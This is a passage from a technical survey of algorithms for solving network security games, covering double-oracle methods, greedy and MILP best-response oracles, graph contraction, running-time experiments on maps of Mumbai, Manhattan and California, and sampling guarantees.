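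A small support also limits how hard the search can be. A search that tracks which allocations have already caught the attacker must distinguish at most 1,024 cases per junction when the support contains ten allocations, but up to about 10³⁰ when it contains a hundred.

### A hard best response in an easy game

Both proofs use a network with one source and one target, where a minimum cut already gives the equilibrium. In the set cover network, three streets leave the source, so two checkpoints catch an optimal attacker with probability 2/3, regardless of the loops at *v*. The 3-SAT network is even easier to solve. In the example, the literal "*x*₁ is true" is on three streets, so guarding them all takes at least three checkpoints. But the defender can catch every attacker with only two, by guarding both streets of a single variable stage.

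So a game can be easy to solve even when computing a best response is hard. The oracle has to handle any mixture, including those no good player would use, and the double oracle may produce some of these before it reaches an equilibrium. If the attacker could use only the three listed paths in the set cover example, solving the game would be as hard as set cover, because its value would be zero exactly when *k* checkpoints can stop every listed path. The actual game is easy because the attacker can also choose paths that avoid the loops.

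The two problems are equally hard when the attacker picks a target and doesn't have to travel to it. In *The Mysteries of Security Games*, Haifeng Xu fixes the collection of defender pure strategies, each of which protects some set of targets, and lets the payoffs vary freely. He proves that the zero-sum equilibrium can be computed in polynomial time if and only if the defender's best response can. The best response here is the pure strategy whose protected targets have the largest total weight.

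One direction uses the linear program for the attacker's strategy, which has one constraint for each defender pure strategy. A best-response oracle can find a violated constraint or confirm that none is violated. This is enough to solve the program in polynomial time, by a theorem of Grötschel, Lovász and Schrijver.

The other direction uses the freedom to choose payoffs. To test whether the defender can protect each target *i* with probability at least *c*ᵢ, where every *c*ᵢ is less than 1, we set the attacker's payoff at target *i* to 1/(1 − *c*ᵢ) if the attack succeeds and zero otherwise. An attacker who picks this target expects at most 1 exactly when the defender protects it with probability at least *c*ᵢ, so the defender can protect every target as required exactly when the value of the game is at most 1. Another theorem by the same three authors turns a fast test of this kind into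 a fast method for finding the pure strategy with the largest total weight.

Xu excludes games in which the attacker chooses a path, because their payoffs don't have the simple form his proof requires. In the checkpoint game with one target, every path is worth the same, so we can't choose payoffs that would make finding the equilibrium also solve set cover. When target values differ, Jain and colleagues prove that the oracle problems are hard, but not that the equilibrium is hard to compute.

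*Optimal Escape Interdiction on Transportation Networks* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2017) proved that computing an equilibrium is NP-hard in a game where both players move. Police officers drive between junctions and wait at them while an attacker tries to leave the city. The attacker chooses a route and how long to spend on each road, subject to a minimum time that depends on traffic. A road at full capacity takes at least 15 percent longer to travel than an empty one, and a road at twice its capacity takes at least 3.4 times as long.

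Černý and colleagues give a simpler proof for layered graphs with a single defender. The defender turns one of two ways at each junction in a series, and each turn sets one variable of a 3-SAT problem to true or false. The attacker picks a clause and follows its road past the same stages. The defender catches the attacker if any of the turns makes that clause true.

If some choice of values satisfies every clause, a defender who makes the corresponding turns always catches the attacker. If not, every defender path leaves at least one clause unsatisfied, so an attacker who picks a clause at random sometimes escapes, even against a mixed strategy. The value of the game is therefore zero exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution. All targets have the same value here, so the difficulty does not come from unequal targets.

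### Settling for an improvement

For most of a run, the double oracle needs only an improving strategy, and there are much faster ways to find one than solving a MILP to optimality.

For stationary checkpoints, a greedy rule works well. It puts the first checkpoint on the street that stops the most valuable set of paths, removes those paths from the list, and repeats until all *k* checkpoints are placed. Suppose the best allocation stops paths with a total value of *W*, and the greedy rule has so far stopped less. Adding all *k* checkpoints of the best allocation would make up the shortfall, so at least one of them would make up at least 1/*k* of it. The next greedy choice does at least as well, so each choice removes at least 1/*k* of the remaining shortfall. After *k* choices, the shortfall is at most (1 − 1/*k*)ᵏ*W*, so the greedy rule achieves at least 75 percent of the best possible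 total with two checkpoints and more than 63 percent with any larger number.

This argument fails for officers who drive around, because an early choice affects which junctions they can reach later. Zhang and colleagues still try a greedy rule first because it is quick. It checks every combination of officer and junction, picks the one that intercepts the remaining attacker paths with the highest total probability, and removes those paths. The attacker's quick search is a modified Dijkstra's algorithm that keeps only the safest route found so far to each junction. It can miss the best response, because a route that is slightly riskier so far may be much safer later.

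Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, EIGS, calls the exact defender program only when the greedy rule finds no improvement. It calls the exact attacker program, the harder of the two, only when nothing else in the round has produced an improvement. EIGS could handle a grid of 8 by 8 junctions, but an otherwise identical version that called each exact program whenever the matching quick search failed could not. When Zhang and colleagues removed the exact programs altogether, the defender's strategies became significantly worse. To test the strategies fairly, they computed the attacker's exact best response to each final strategy.

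For larger maps, the program solves a restricted game in which each officer drives to one junction and stays there, and the attacker always drives as fast as possible. Driving slowly can't help the attacker against officers who never leave their posts, so restricting the attacker doesn't make the defender's strategy worse. Restricting the officers can make it worse, but in most of the tests it performed about as well as EIGS. The program also removes junctions where no officer ever appears and replaces the routes through them with direct links, which allowed it to handle grids with 324 junctions.

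Stopping the MILP solver early also saves time. Černý and colleagues limited the commercial solver Gurobi to one second per oracle call, except every 20 rounds, when they let it finish. They did this because Gurobi often found a good path quickly and then spent most of its time proving that no better one existed. On a map of Lower Manhattan, the time limit made the whole algorithm up to about three times faster, with almost no change in the number of strategies it generated. They also tried deleting strategies that had gone unused for 50 rounds, but this removed almost none, because most paths kept returning to the equilibrium in combination with others.

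### What an early stop still proves

A path or allocation from an approximate oracle is still a real strategy, so adding it keeps the restricted game valid. But if a heuristic or neural network finds no improvement, that doesn't prove the algorithm has reached an equilibrium.

A MILP solver can provide the missing proof even if it stops early, because it keeps both the best answer found so far and a bound on the best possible answer. In this made-up example, the restricted value is 0.51 and the solver has stopped early for both players.

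| Oracle | Attacker's payoff in the best response found | Solver's bound |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | 0.52 | no path earns more than 0.58 |
| Defender | 0.50 | no allocation holds the attacker below 0.47 |

The solver has proved only that the value of the game lies between 0.47 and 0.58, so the equilibrium gap could be as large as 0.11, even though the two responses give an apparent gap of only 0.02. Černý and colleagues warn against stopping on the basis of the apparent gap. When it gets close to their tolerance, they double the solver's time limit and let it continue from where it stopped, until a larger gap appears or the solver finishes.

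The two bounds are independent, so the defender can use an exact attacker oracle to compute the largest expected loss from the current strategy, even if the defender's own oracle is a heuristic. The greedy rule for checkpoints also gives a bound, though a weak one. Suppose there is one target worth 1, and the rule places two checkpoints that stop the attacker with probability 0.45. No allocation can stop the attacker with probability above 0.45/0.75 = 0.60, so the attacker's mixture guarantees a payoff of at least 0.40.

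Some approximate oracles have a guarantee that carries over to the whole game. *Solving Zero-sum Games using Best Response Oracles with Applications to Search Games* (Hellerstein, Lidbetter and Pirutinsky, 2018) studies games with positive payoffs in which the maximising player has few strategies and the minimising player has very many. The minimising player's oracle returns a strategy whose payoff is at most α times the lowest possible. If the value of the game is *V*, the paper's method finds a strategy that guarantees the maximising player at least *V*/α and a strategy for the minimising player that holds the payoff to at most α*V*. A faster version adds a small error, whose size the user can choose.

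The faster version is a form of the weighting algorithm described earlier, which builds a mixed strategy one reply at a time. It keeps weights only for the maximising player's short list, avoiding the enormous number the checkpoint game would need. Hellerstein and colleagues apply it to a search for an object hidden in one of several boxes, some of which the searcher must open before others. Known scheduling algorithms provide an oracle for this search with α = 2.

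The greedy rule for checkpoints doesn't qualify as such an oracle. If the best allocation stops every path and the greedy one stops 75 percent of them, the attacker's expected payoff rises from 0 to 1/4, which is more than α times 0 for any finite α.

### A faster oracle that assumes independence

Samanta and colleagues avoid the attacker's MILP by changing how they calculate the probability of escape. In their game, police units follow timetables through a road network copied once per time step. Let *P*(*n*, *t*) be the total probability of the timetables that put a unit at junction *n* at time *t*. Samanta and colleagues assume that interceptions at different places and times are independent, so the probability of escape along a route is

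Π (1 − *P*(*n*, *t*)), multiplied over the junctions and times on the route.

Because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, if each stop has length −log(1 − *P*(*n*, *t*)), the shortest route is the one with the highest product of the values 1 − *P*(*n*, *t*). Dijkstra's algorithm finds this route. The running time depends on the size of the layered graph and no longer on hard combinations of timetables.

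The assumption would be reasonable for cameras that fail independently, but a police timetable determines all of a unit's stops at once. Suppose that with probability 1/2 the defender plays a timetable that covers two stops on the attacker's route, and otherwise the police are elsewhere. The attacker escapes with probability 1/2, but the formula gives 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

The formula can also overestimate the attacker's chance of getting through. If one timetable covers the first stop, another covers the second, and the defender plays each with probability 1/2, the attacker never gets through, but the formula again gives 1/4.

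Such errors can make the oracle choose the wrong route. Suppose the attacker can choose between the first route above, with a true escape probability of 1/2, and another that passes a single stop covered with probability 0.7. The formula correctly gives 0.3 for the second route, which is more than the 1/4 it gives for the first, so the oracle chooses the second. The attacker oracle that Samanta and colleagues call exact is exact only for the model with independent interceptions, so its answer is not a valid upper bound on what the attacker can achieve against real timetables.

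Samanta and colleagues' defender oracle is a greedy heuristic. It gives each attacker route a colour and repeatedly sends a unit to the nearest reachable junction with a colour not yet covered. All colours count equally, even if the attacker uses one route 90 percent of the time and another 1 percent. They prove that covering every colour within a time limit is NP-complete, and state that their heuristic has no guaranteed approximation ratio. The algorithm stops when neither oracle finds anything new, but either player may still have a better response in the original game.

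Samanta and colleagues tested the method on a map of central Kolkata with 461 junctions and 1,020 one-way road segments. Each of the 25 instances had four police units and two exits. The benchmark, a double oracle with the exact MILPs of Zhang and colleagues, classified 13 instances as infeasible. Samanta and colleagues say this is because the attacker could not reach an exit in time. But their own method gives capture probabilities between 0.396 and 0.907 for these instances, and it is unclear what these numbers mean if no escape route exists.

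In the 12 remaining instances, the new method was about 2 to 11 times faster. The two methods agreed in seven and differed in five. The table shows those five, plus rows 4 and 19, which repeat the inputs of rows 2 and 21.

| Row | Capture probability, exact benchmark | Capture probability, new method | Gap | A unit starts at the crime scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.615 | 0.385 | no |
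| 4 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | no |
| 6 | 1.000 | 0.796 | 0.204 | no |
| 19 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | yes |
| 20 | 1.000 | 0.638 | 0.362 | yes |
| 21 | 1.000 | 0.792 | 0.208 | yes |
| 25 | 1.000 | 0.914 | 0.086 | yes |

Samanta and colleagues call the results close to the benchmark, but a gap of 0.385 means that the method gives a 38.5 percent chance of escape where the benchmark gives zero. Rows 2 and 4 have the same police locations, crime scene, speeds, time limit, exits and running times to the millisecond, but different capture probabilities. So do rows 19 and 21. Neither oracle, as described, makes random choices that could explain these differences.

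In rows 20, 21 and 25, a police unit starts at the same junction as the attacker. Under the rules of the game, it catches the attacker immediately, so the capture probability should be 1, but the reported figures are lower. The way the method assigns lengths may explain this. It attaches the length of each stop to the roads leading into it, and no road leads into the starting point at time zero, so the shortest-path search ignores an interception there.

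The benchmark's capture probability was exactly 0 or 1 in all 12 feasible instances. The defender did not need to randomise to do as well as possible in any of them, so they provide little evidence about how the method performs when a mixed strategy is necessary. The paper also calculates the new method's capture probabilities with the independence formula, so the gaps could come from poor patrols, the formula, or both. Computing the attacker's exact best response to the final patrol strategy, as Zhang and colleagues did for their heuristics, would separate the two causes.

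## How many rounds it takes: measurements and worst cases

The double oracle's running time depends on how many rounds it needs and how long each round takes. The proof that it stops guarantees only that it will do so by the time it has gone through every strategy of both players. In practice, Zhang and Sandholm note, tens or hundreds of rounds are usually enough for strong play, even in games with far too many strategies to list. But running times for path games range from under a second to many hours, and the size of the map explains only part of the difference.

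### Checkpoints in southern Mumbai

In 2011, Jain and colleagues timed RUGGED, their double oracle for the checkpoint game, on three maps of southern Mumbai. They used a desktop computer with a 2.8 GHz processor and 2 GB of memory. The maps had two to four sources on their borders and two to four targets, with more of both on the larger maps. The table gives the running times in seconds.

| Checkpoints | 45 junctions | 129 junctions | 252 junctions |
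|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 6.63 | 17.19 |
| 2 | 6.43 | 32.55 | 626.25 |
| 3 | 22.58 | 486.48 | 2,014.14 |
| 4 | 33.42 | 3,140.23 | 34,344.70 |

With one checkpoint, the largest map took 19 times as long to solve as the smallest. Going from one checkpoint to four multiplied the time by about 2,000 on the largest map, from 17 seconds to nine and a half hours, but by only 37 on the smallest.

Jain and colleagues also tracked the bounds on the game's value during a run with two checkpoints. The graph had 50 nodes in a fixed order, with a one-way edge from each node to every later one. After about 210 rounds, the upper and lower bounds were within 10 units of each other, or 1 percent of the highest target value. The exact solution took 310 rounds, so closing that gap took about a third of the run. By the end, each player's list had only a few hundred strategies, although the graph allows 749,700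 allocations and about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ paths from the first node to the last.

A similar graph with 40 nodes and five checkpoints took 108 seconds on average. It allows about 2.4 × 10¹² allocations, over 200 times as many as the largest Mumbai game, but RUGGED solved it about 300 times faster. This may be partly because Jain and colleagues define these graphs with a single target. With one target, the attacker only has to choose a route, and a minimum cut gives the equilibrium.

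### Cheaper rounds and a better start

RUGGED solves a mixed-integer program for each player in every round. In 2013, Jain and colleagues introduced SNARES, which runs a quick search first and solves the exact program only if that search fails to improve the player's payoff by more than 0.001. The defender's quick search is the greedy rule from the last section, and the attacker's is a modified Dijkstra's algorithm like the one described there. The attacker's search records which allocations have already caught the attacker, so it counts each only once. SNARES stops only when the exact programs find no improvement above 0.001, so its solution is as reliable as RUGGED's.

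SNARES also starts with better lists. It finds a minimum cut between the sources and the most valuable target, and draws several allocations from the streets in that cut. For each allocation, it adds a short attacker path that avoids the checkpoints if possible.

Jain and colleagues tested these changes separately on 30 random networks with 50 junctions, five targets and three checkpoints. They scattered the junctions over a square and joined any two that were close enough, which gives networks somewhat like real road maps. They ran the tests on a computer with a 2.3 GHz processor and 16 GB of memory.

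| Version | Average time in seconds |
|---|---|
| RUGGED | 329.69 |
| RUGGED, starting with random allocations | 435.24 |
| RUGGED, starting with SNARES's lists | 76.67 |
| Quick search for the defender only | 33.58 |
| Quick searches for both players | 4.46 |

With both quick searches, SNARES needed the attacker's exact program in 16 percent of rounds and the defender's in only 2 percent.

A better starting list doesn't always help. In 2011, Jain and colleagues started RUGGED with allocations from minimum cuts, allocations around the sources or targets, and allocations from RANGER, the approximation based on edge probabilities. None of these made it significantly faster, and some made it slower because the defender's list was longer from the beginning. SNARES's starting lists, by contrast, concentrate on the most valuable target, which tends to dominate the first few rounds, and include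 the attacker's replies.

The quick searches became more important as the networks grew. On networks with 150 junctions, three targets and three checkpoints, RUGGED took 6,021 seconds. SNARES's starting lists alone reduced this to 4,153 seconds, the quick searches alone to 20, and both together to 6.5. The last figure is 0.11 percent of RUGGED's time, not 1.08 percent as the paper states. With 200 junctions, RUGGED ran out of memory in 26 of 30 runs.

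On the Mumbai map with 252 junctions and four checkpoints, SNARES took 31 seconds and RUGGED took nine and a half hours. The RUGGED times are identical to those from 2011, so the two algorithms probably ran on different computers. But SNARES was also about 900 times faster on the 150-junction networks, where Jain and colleagues ran both algorithms, so hardware can explain only a small part of the difference.

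SNARES could also solve the game for the whole city, which has 9,503 junctions and 20,416 streets. The table gives average times in seconds over 30 runs with three sources.

| Targets | 1 checkpoint | 5 checkpoints | 10 checkpoints | 15 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18.23 | 1,209.37 | 27.26 | 12.64 |
| 8 | 27.12 | 7,289.03 | 129.51 | 101.09 |

The paper's text attributes the time of 101.09 seconds to ten checkpoints, but its table lists it for 15. On the same map, games with five checkpoints took up to 270 times as long to solve as games with one. With more than five, the games became easier again. Jain and colleagues had expected this pattern from earlier work on security games. A likely reason is that a defender with one checkpoint has few options, while one with many can close off the most valuable targets and has little left to decide. The hardest games are in between, where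 the defender has enough checkpoints for many useful combinations but not enough to block everything.

Extra streets can make a game harder even if the number of junctions stays the same. When Jain and colleagues increased the maximum distance between joined junctions, all versions of the algorithm took longer. At a maximum of 0.3 in a square with sides of length 1, most RUGGED runs on 50 junctions didn't finish within three hours, while SNARES took 9 seconds. Denser networks have more paths and fewer bottlenecks where one checkpoint can stop many paths at once, and the test doesn't separate these two effects.

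### Shrinking the map first

*Simplifying Urban Network Security Games with Cut-Based Graph Contraction* (Iwashita, Ohori and colleagues) reduces the map before solving the game. Its algorithm, MiCANS (2016), first selects a small set of streets that may receive checkpoints. The attacker can use every other street without risk, so the algorithm removes each one and merges the junctions at its two ends.

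Reducing the map doesn't weaken the defender's guarantee. Every route through the city crosses the same selected streets as some route through the reduced map, so a defender strategy guarantees the same limit on the attacker's payoff on both maps. The only possible loss comes from selecting the wrong streets.

MiCANS starts with a minimum cut that separates the sources from the most valuable targets. It solves the reduced game, checks which targets the attacker chooses with positive probability, and adds a minimum cut around those targets. It repeats these steps until it finds no new streets.

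MiCANS also replaces *w* streets that join the same two merged junctions with a single edge, because the defender has no reason to favour one street over another. If the defender guards *d* of the *w* streets at random, the attacker gets through with probability 1 − *d*/*w*.

In the four-road example with two checkpoints, three parallel roads lead to a target *t*₁ worth 1, and a fourth road leads from *t*₁ to a target *t*₂ worth 2. MiCANS first selects the fourth road, which is the minimum cut for *t*₂. With a checkpoint there, the attacker goes to *t*₁ instead, so MiCANS adds the three parallel roads and combines them into one edge. This reduces the payoff table from 6 × 6 to 2 × 2.

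| Checkpoints | Stop at *t*₁ | Continue to *t*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Two on the parallel roads | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| One on a parallel road, one on the fourth road | 2/3 | 0 |

If the defender plays the first row with probability 2/3, the attacker's expected payoff is 4/9 at either target, which is the value of the original game.

On 400 random road networks with up to 300 by 300 junctions, the reduced map never had more than 200 attacker paths. Its size depended mainly on the number of targets, with no direct relation to the size of the original map. MiCANS can therefore list all the attacker's paths on the reduced map and use column generation only for the defender.

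Iwashita and colleagues tested the method on a Mumbai map with 21,132 junctions, using a 2.9 GHz computer with 10 GB of memory. With four or eight targets and up to 15 checkpoints, every run took between 10 and 30 seconds, including 10 seconds to read the data. Their own implementation of SNARES often didn't finish overnight with five checkpoints, though Jain and colleagues reported averages of two hours or less. The two groups used different versions of the map, and Iwashita and colleagues chose the sources and targets at random. They found that small changes in these locations greatly affected SNARES's running time.

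Unlike SNARES, MiCANS doesn't guarantee an optimal solution. Iwashita and colleagues compared it with SNARES on about 23,000 small random games and found the same value in more than 99 percent of them. In the worst case, the expected damage was 12.9 percent above the optimum. These games had at most five targets and five checkpoints, and the comparison left out those that SNARES couldn't solve. It therefore doesn't show how close MiCANS comes to the optimum on large maps, where it is most useful.

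In one case where MiCANS failed, the best set of streets included a cut that was not a minimum cut, and MiCANS searches only minimum cuts. A user who needs the exact optimum can pass the MiCANS allocations to SNARES as a starting list. In preliminary tests on small networks, this made SNARES five times faster on average.

### When both players move

*Layered Graph Security Games* compares the double oracle with a linear program that lists every path for both players. In these games, both players choose routes through a map copied once for each time step. Černý and colleagues ran the tests on a 2.9 GHz server processor with eight threads and 32 GB of memory. They stopped the double oracle when the equilibrium gap fell below 0.001 and allowed six hours per game. They solved 20 instances of each game that had random elements.

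Both methods were tested on a grid of 5 by 5 junctions and on a map of Lower Manhattan with 87 junctions and 191 streets. The full linear program failed to solve modestly sized games within six hours, while the double oracle could solve much larger ones. The equilibria used a tiny fraction of the possible paths. The final restricted games were at most about two to five times as large as the equilibrium supports, so the algorithm generated relatively few unnecessary strategies.

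This helps explain why deleting unused strategies, which the last section described, brought no benefit. The one-second limit on the exact search helped only by shortening each round.

On the same maps and with the same target values, pursuit games took longer to solve than games in which the attacker must stay at a target to set up a bomb, even though the bomb game has a larger layered graph, with extra nodes to record how long the attacker has been waiting. Černý and colleagues attribute the longer times to harder best-response problems in the pursuit game. In the Manhattan solutions, the defender could concentrate on the valuable targets in the bomb game because the attacker had to wait there. In the pursuit game, where the attacker only had to avoid capture, the defender patrolled the area around the attacker's starting points.

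In another test, a larger game took less time to solve. The game models poachers entering Minnewaska State Park in New York, on a map with 138 junctions and 201 edges, where junctions closer to an animal habitat are worth more. Allowing more time steps adds paths, and running times at first rose as expected. But when the game had about 10¹⁰ paths, running times fell and began to vary widely between instances.

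The extra time had brought new junctions within the attacker's reach. In one instance, an attacker with 20 steps split the attacks among several junctions near the centre of the park. With one more step, the attacker could reach a junction right next to a rich habitat and went there almost every time. A junction's value was proportional to 1/*z*, where *z* is its distance from the habitat, so a junction very close to a habitat could be worth far more than all the others. When Černý and colleagues replaced 1/*z* with e^(−*z*), which never exceeds 1, both the drop in running time and the wide variation disappeared.

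Whether the attacker gains by hurrying or waiting also matters. In a game where the attacker must reach an exit, Černý and colleagues multiplied the payoff by γ for every time step before the exit. With γ = 0.9, a ten-step delay reduces the payoff to 35 percent, so the attacker takes a fairly direct route to the exit. With γ = 1.1, the same delay multiplies the payoff by 2.6. The attacker then wants to stay as long as possible without getting caught, which requires a very unpredictable route.

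On the 5 by 5 grid, with the map and time limit fixed, running times and the sizes of the supports and restricted games rose steeply once γ was above 1. On a map of Bakhmut in Ukraine with 721 junctions, Černý and colleagues tested only values of γ up to 1, and increasing γ had less effect. The players started far apart there, so most early moves made little difference to whether they would meet.

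### A much larger map with additive payoffs

The payoff in *Contested Route Planning* is additive, so a shortest-path search finds the attacker's best response, which makes much larger maps solvable. Černý and colleagues used the same type of processor as in the layered-graph tests, with a free linear-programming solver and their own unoptimized Python code for both oracles.

The largest map Černý and colleagues used was of Southern California, with 56,410 junctions. When the defender had a budget of 6, enough to disrupt up to six roads, the algorithm finished in 84.08 seconds after 140 rounds. RUGGED took about 400 times as long on a Mumbai map with less than 0.5% as many junctions, but it ran on an older computer and solved the game exactly, whereas Černý and colleagues stopped when the equilibrium gap fell to 0.1. For comparison, the vehicle's penalty for crossing a disrupted road is 1,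 or 3 if the road is a bridge.

A smaller map of the Donetsk region in Ukraine, with 5,730 junctions and 18,110 roads, shows how the defender's budget affects the number of rounds.

| Defender's budget | Time in seconds | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.24 | 19 |
| 2 | 1.35 | 23 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 32 |
| 4 | 1.99 | 36 |
| 5 | 2.20 | 40 |
| 6 | 2.67 | 49 |

On the Donetsk map, a round took about 0.05 to 0.07 seconds at every budget, so nearly all of the increase in time comes from extra rounds. The California map has about ten times as many junctions. With a budget of 6, each round there took 0.60 seconds, 11 times as long as on the Donetsk map, but the number of rounds was only about three times as high. With a shortest-path oracle, a larger map mainly slows each round, while the number of rounds depends more on how many good alternatives the players have.

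Bottlenecks had a large effect on the outcome. On the California map with a budget of 3, the vehicle met exactly two disruptions, one on a bridge, with probability 0.98. Every good route passed through places the defender could disrupt within that budget. On the Donetsk map, which has a denser road network, the vehicle avoided every disruption about half the time, even against a budget of 6. At a budget of 6, the California game still needed more rounds than the Donetsk game, so bottlenecks don't guarantee that a game is solved in few rounds.

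### A game whose equilibrium needs every path

Zhang and Sandholm constructed games in which the double oracle needs exponentially many rounds. In the simplest, one player writes down a string of *k* zeros and ones, and the other wins only by guessing every bit correctly. The writer has to choose all 2ᵏ strings with equal probability, since otherwise the guesser could choose the most likely string. The guesser has to do the same, because the writer could use a string that the guesser never tries.

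The same structure can arise in an ordinary interception game. Suppose a road splits in two and rejoins *k* times in a row. A patrol moves along it at the same time as the attacker and covers one of the two branches at each fork. The attacker, who is in the guesser's position, gets through only by taking the other branch every time, so each patrol route leaves exactly one attacker route open.

With ten forks, each player has 1,024 routes, and the value of the game is 1/1,024 if the target is worth 1. Both players must use all 1,024 routes equally often. Starting from one route each, the double oracle adds at most one route per player in each round, so it needs at least 1,023 rounds to find the exact equilibrium. With 20 forks, it needs more than a million rounds.

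An approximate solution takes far fewer rounds. Once the defender's list has *m* routes and the defender plays each equally often, the attacker gets through with probability at most 1/*m*. Zhang and Sandholm's analysis of the guessing game implies that the gap falls to 1/*m* after about 2*m* rounds, so a gap of 0.01 takes about 200 rounds, however many forks there are. But with ten forks, a gap of 0.01 means the attacker gets through up to ten times as often as against an optimal patrol.

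The equilibrium is easy to describe without listing any paths, because each player can toss a fair coin at every fork. The double oracle requires an exponentially long list only because it represents a mixed strategy as a list of whole paths.

### A simple equilibrium that takes exponentially long to find

Zhang and Sandholm's second game has an equilibrium in which each player uses only one pure strategy. Both players choose a whole number from 0 to 2ᵏ − 1. If the numbers are equal, neither wins anything. Otherwise the higher number wins 1 from the lower, or 2 if it is higher by exactly one. For *k* = 2, the row player's payoffs are:

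| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

In the only equilibrium, both players choose 3, since any lower number loses to it. Suppose the double oracle starts with 0 on both lists. Choosing 2 or 3 against 0 wins 1, but choosing 1 wins 2, so both oracles return 1. In the restricted game with 0 and 1, both players choose 1. The best response to 1 is 2, so the second round adds 2. The third round adds 3, and the fourth confirms that neither player can improve.

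Each round raises the highest number by only one, so with *k* bits this start takes 2ᵏ rounds, or 1,048,576 for *k* = 20. Random starting numbers help only a little, because the higher of two random numbers is on average about two thirds of the way up the range, which leaves about a third to cover one step at a time.

Accepting an approximate solution doesn't help here. When the double oracle starts from 0, each player can gain 2 by switching strategies in any round except the last, so the equilibrium gap stays at 4 until the last round, when it falls to zero. Better tie-breaking doesn't help either, because there is only one best response in every round. The earlier theorem on sparse strategies guarantees that a short list of good strategies exists, but the double oracle may still take exponentially long to find it.

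The game has 2ᵏ strategies per player but a compact description. Each player writes the chosen number in binary, one bit at a time, without seeing the other's bits. To compute the payoff, a computer only has to track which number is ahead and whether the lead could still turn out to be exactly one, so the number of states grows in proportion to *k*.

Each number also corresponds to a path through a layered graph with two choices per step. But the payoff depends on which path stands for the higher number rather than on whether the players meet, so this isn't a path-based security game. The proof therefore doesn't show that a patrol or checkpoint game with such a simple equilibrium can take exponentially many rounds.

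In some of the other examples, the large number of rounds depends on ties between best responses. If every win is worth 1, whatever the difference between the numbers, all higher numbers are equally good responses to 0. An oracle that returns the highest one reaches the equilibrium almost at once, while one that returns the next number up takes about 2ᵏ rounds. Zhang and Sandholm give another example that takes at least 2ᵏ⁻¹ rounds, but only if the algorithm keeps adding responses that don't improve a player's payoff. Requiring a minimum improvement before adding a strategy rules out that example but none of the others.

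For games written out as a tree of possible moves, Zhang and Sandholm cite two variants of the double oracle that are guaranteed to finish in a number of rounds at most polynomial in the size of the tree. This guarantee is of little use for path games, because the tree would be exponentially large. It would need a separate branch for every path, even where paths meet at the same node of a layered graph.

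Even a run with few rounds can be slow if each best response is hard to find. *Modelling Network Resilience* studies a game in which a defender places controllers on some nodes of a network and an attacker deletes others. The defender's score is the number of remaining nodes connected to a controller. A defender who knows which nodes the attacker will delete can easily find the best response, which is to put the controllers in the largest pieces that remain. Finding the attacker's best response to a known placement is NP-complete, because it can require finding a clique, a group of nodes that are all directly linked to one another. The best-response problems are also NP-complete when the opponent plays a mixed strategy, as in the double oracle.

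## Solving the game from sampled paths

The double oracle searches all of each player's strategies in every round, and this search is often the slowest step. The simplest way to avoid it is to draw some strategies at random for both players, solve the smaller game limited to those strategies with a linear program, and play the solution. *Randomized Sampling for Large Zero-Sum Games* (Bopardikar, Borri and colleagues, 2013) derives how many strategies to draw and what the solution guarantees.

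### What a random sample guarantees

The defender draws *m* allocations and *n* paths, solves the game between them, and plays the resulting mixture. Let *v* be the value of this small game, which is the most the attacker can expect from the sampled paths. The attacker also draws paths at random, independently but from the same distribution, and mixes at most *b* of them in any way. The attacker's expected payoff then exceeds *v* with probability at most δ, provided that

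*n* ≥ *b* × ((*m* + 1)/δ − 1), with the second factor rounded up.

With 100 allocations, an attacker who samples ten paths, and δ = 1 percent, the defender needs to sample 100,990 paths, whether the network has a million paths or 10²⁴.

To see why, we can divide the defender's sampled paths into *K* groups of *b*. The linear program chooses *m* probabilities and the bound *v*, so it has *m* + 1 variables. At most *m* + 1 of the groups determine its solution, and removing any other group leaves the solution unchanged. We can then add the attacker's paths as one more group. The attacker can earn more than *v* from these paths only if their group is among those that determine the solution of the enlarged program. All *K* + 1 groups come from the same distribution, so the probability of this is at most (*m* + 1)/(*K* + 1), regardless of the total number of paths.

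This probability is also an average over the defender's own draws, so a police force that samples once and uses the same mixture all year may be relying on an unlucky sample. Bopardikar and colleagues give a stronger bound for this case. In the same example, a defender who samples 159,500 paths can be 99.999 percent certain that the chosen mixture carries a risk of at most 1 percent. The defender can also test any mixture by drawing 11,520 fresh paths and recording the highest payoff among them, which gives the same assurance for that payoff.

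Bopardikar and colleagues tried the method on a game in which one player hides a treasure at one of ten points and the other walks from point to point to find it. The searcher has 10! = 3,628,800 routes. The stronger bound requires the hider to sample 36,690 routes if the searcher samples ten, and 3,669,000, more than the total number of routes, if the searcher samples 1,000. In the experiments, much smaller samples, followed by a test on fresh routes, gave hiding strategies that were almost as good.

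The guarantee also doesn't ensure that *v* is close to the value of the full game. In the two-bridge network, the defender has to use both bridges to limit the attacker to 1/2. A random sample of ten of the 42 streets includes both bridges only about 5 percent of the time.

### An attacker who scouts

The guarantee assumes an attacker who samples, but the attacker in a security game may have watched the defender for months. In the earlier example, the patrol covers one branch at each fork of a road. With 20 forks, the attacker has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible routes, and each patrol route leaves exactly one of them open.

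An attacker who knows the defender's single patrol route can always get through by taking the other branch at every fork. If the defender tests the patrol against 1,000 attacker routes drawn uniformly, the sample misses this open route with probability (1 − 2⁻²⁰)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.9 percent, and the patrol appears to stop everyone. That is nearly true for an attacker who samples ten routes, since the chance that they include the open one is about 1 in 100,000.

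Sampling more patrol routes helps only a little. With 100 routes, the small game still almost always has a value of 0. Bopardikar and colleagues break ties by choosing the most even mixture, so an attacker who knows the mixture gets through about 1 percent of the time, roughly 10,000 times as often as against an optimal patrol.

The defender would have to sample about 4.8 million attacker routes, more than four times the total number, to have a 99 percent chance of including the one open route. A best-response search against a single patrol route finds the open route immediately.

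Bopardikar and colleagues also cover attackers who draw from a different distribution. The required sample grows by a mismatch factor μ, which limits how much more likely any event can be under the attacker's distribution than under the defender's. For an attacker who always takes one particular route out of 2²⁰, μ is 2²⁰, so the defender needs over a million times as many samples. With the original sample size, the risk rises from δ to μδ. (The paper prints δ/μ, but its own formulas give μδ.)

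### Drawing a random path

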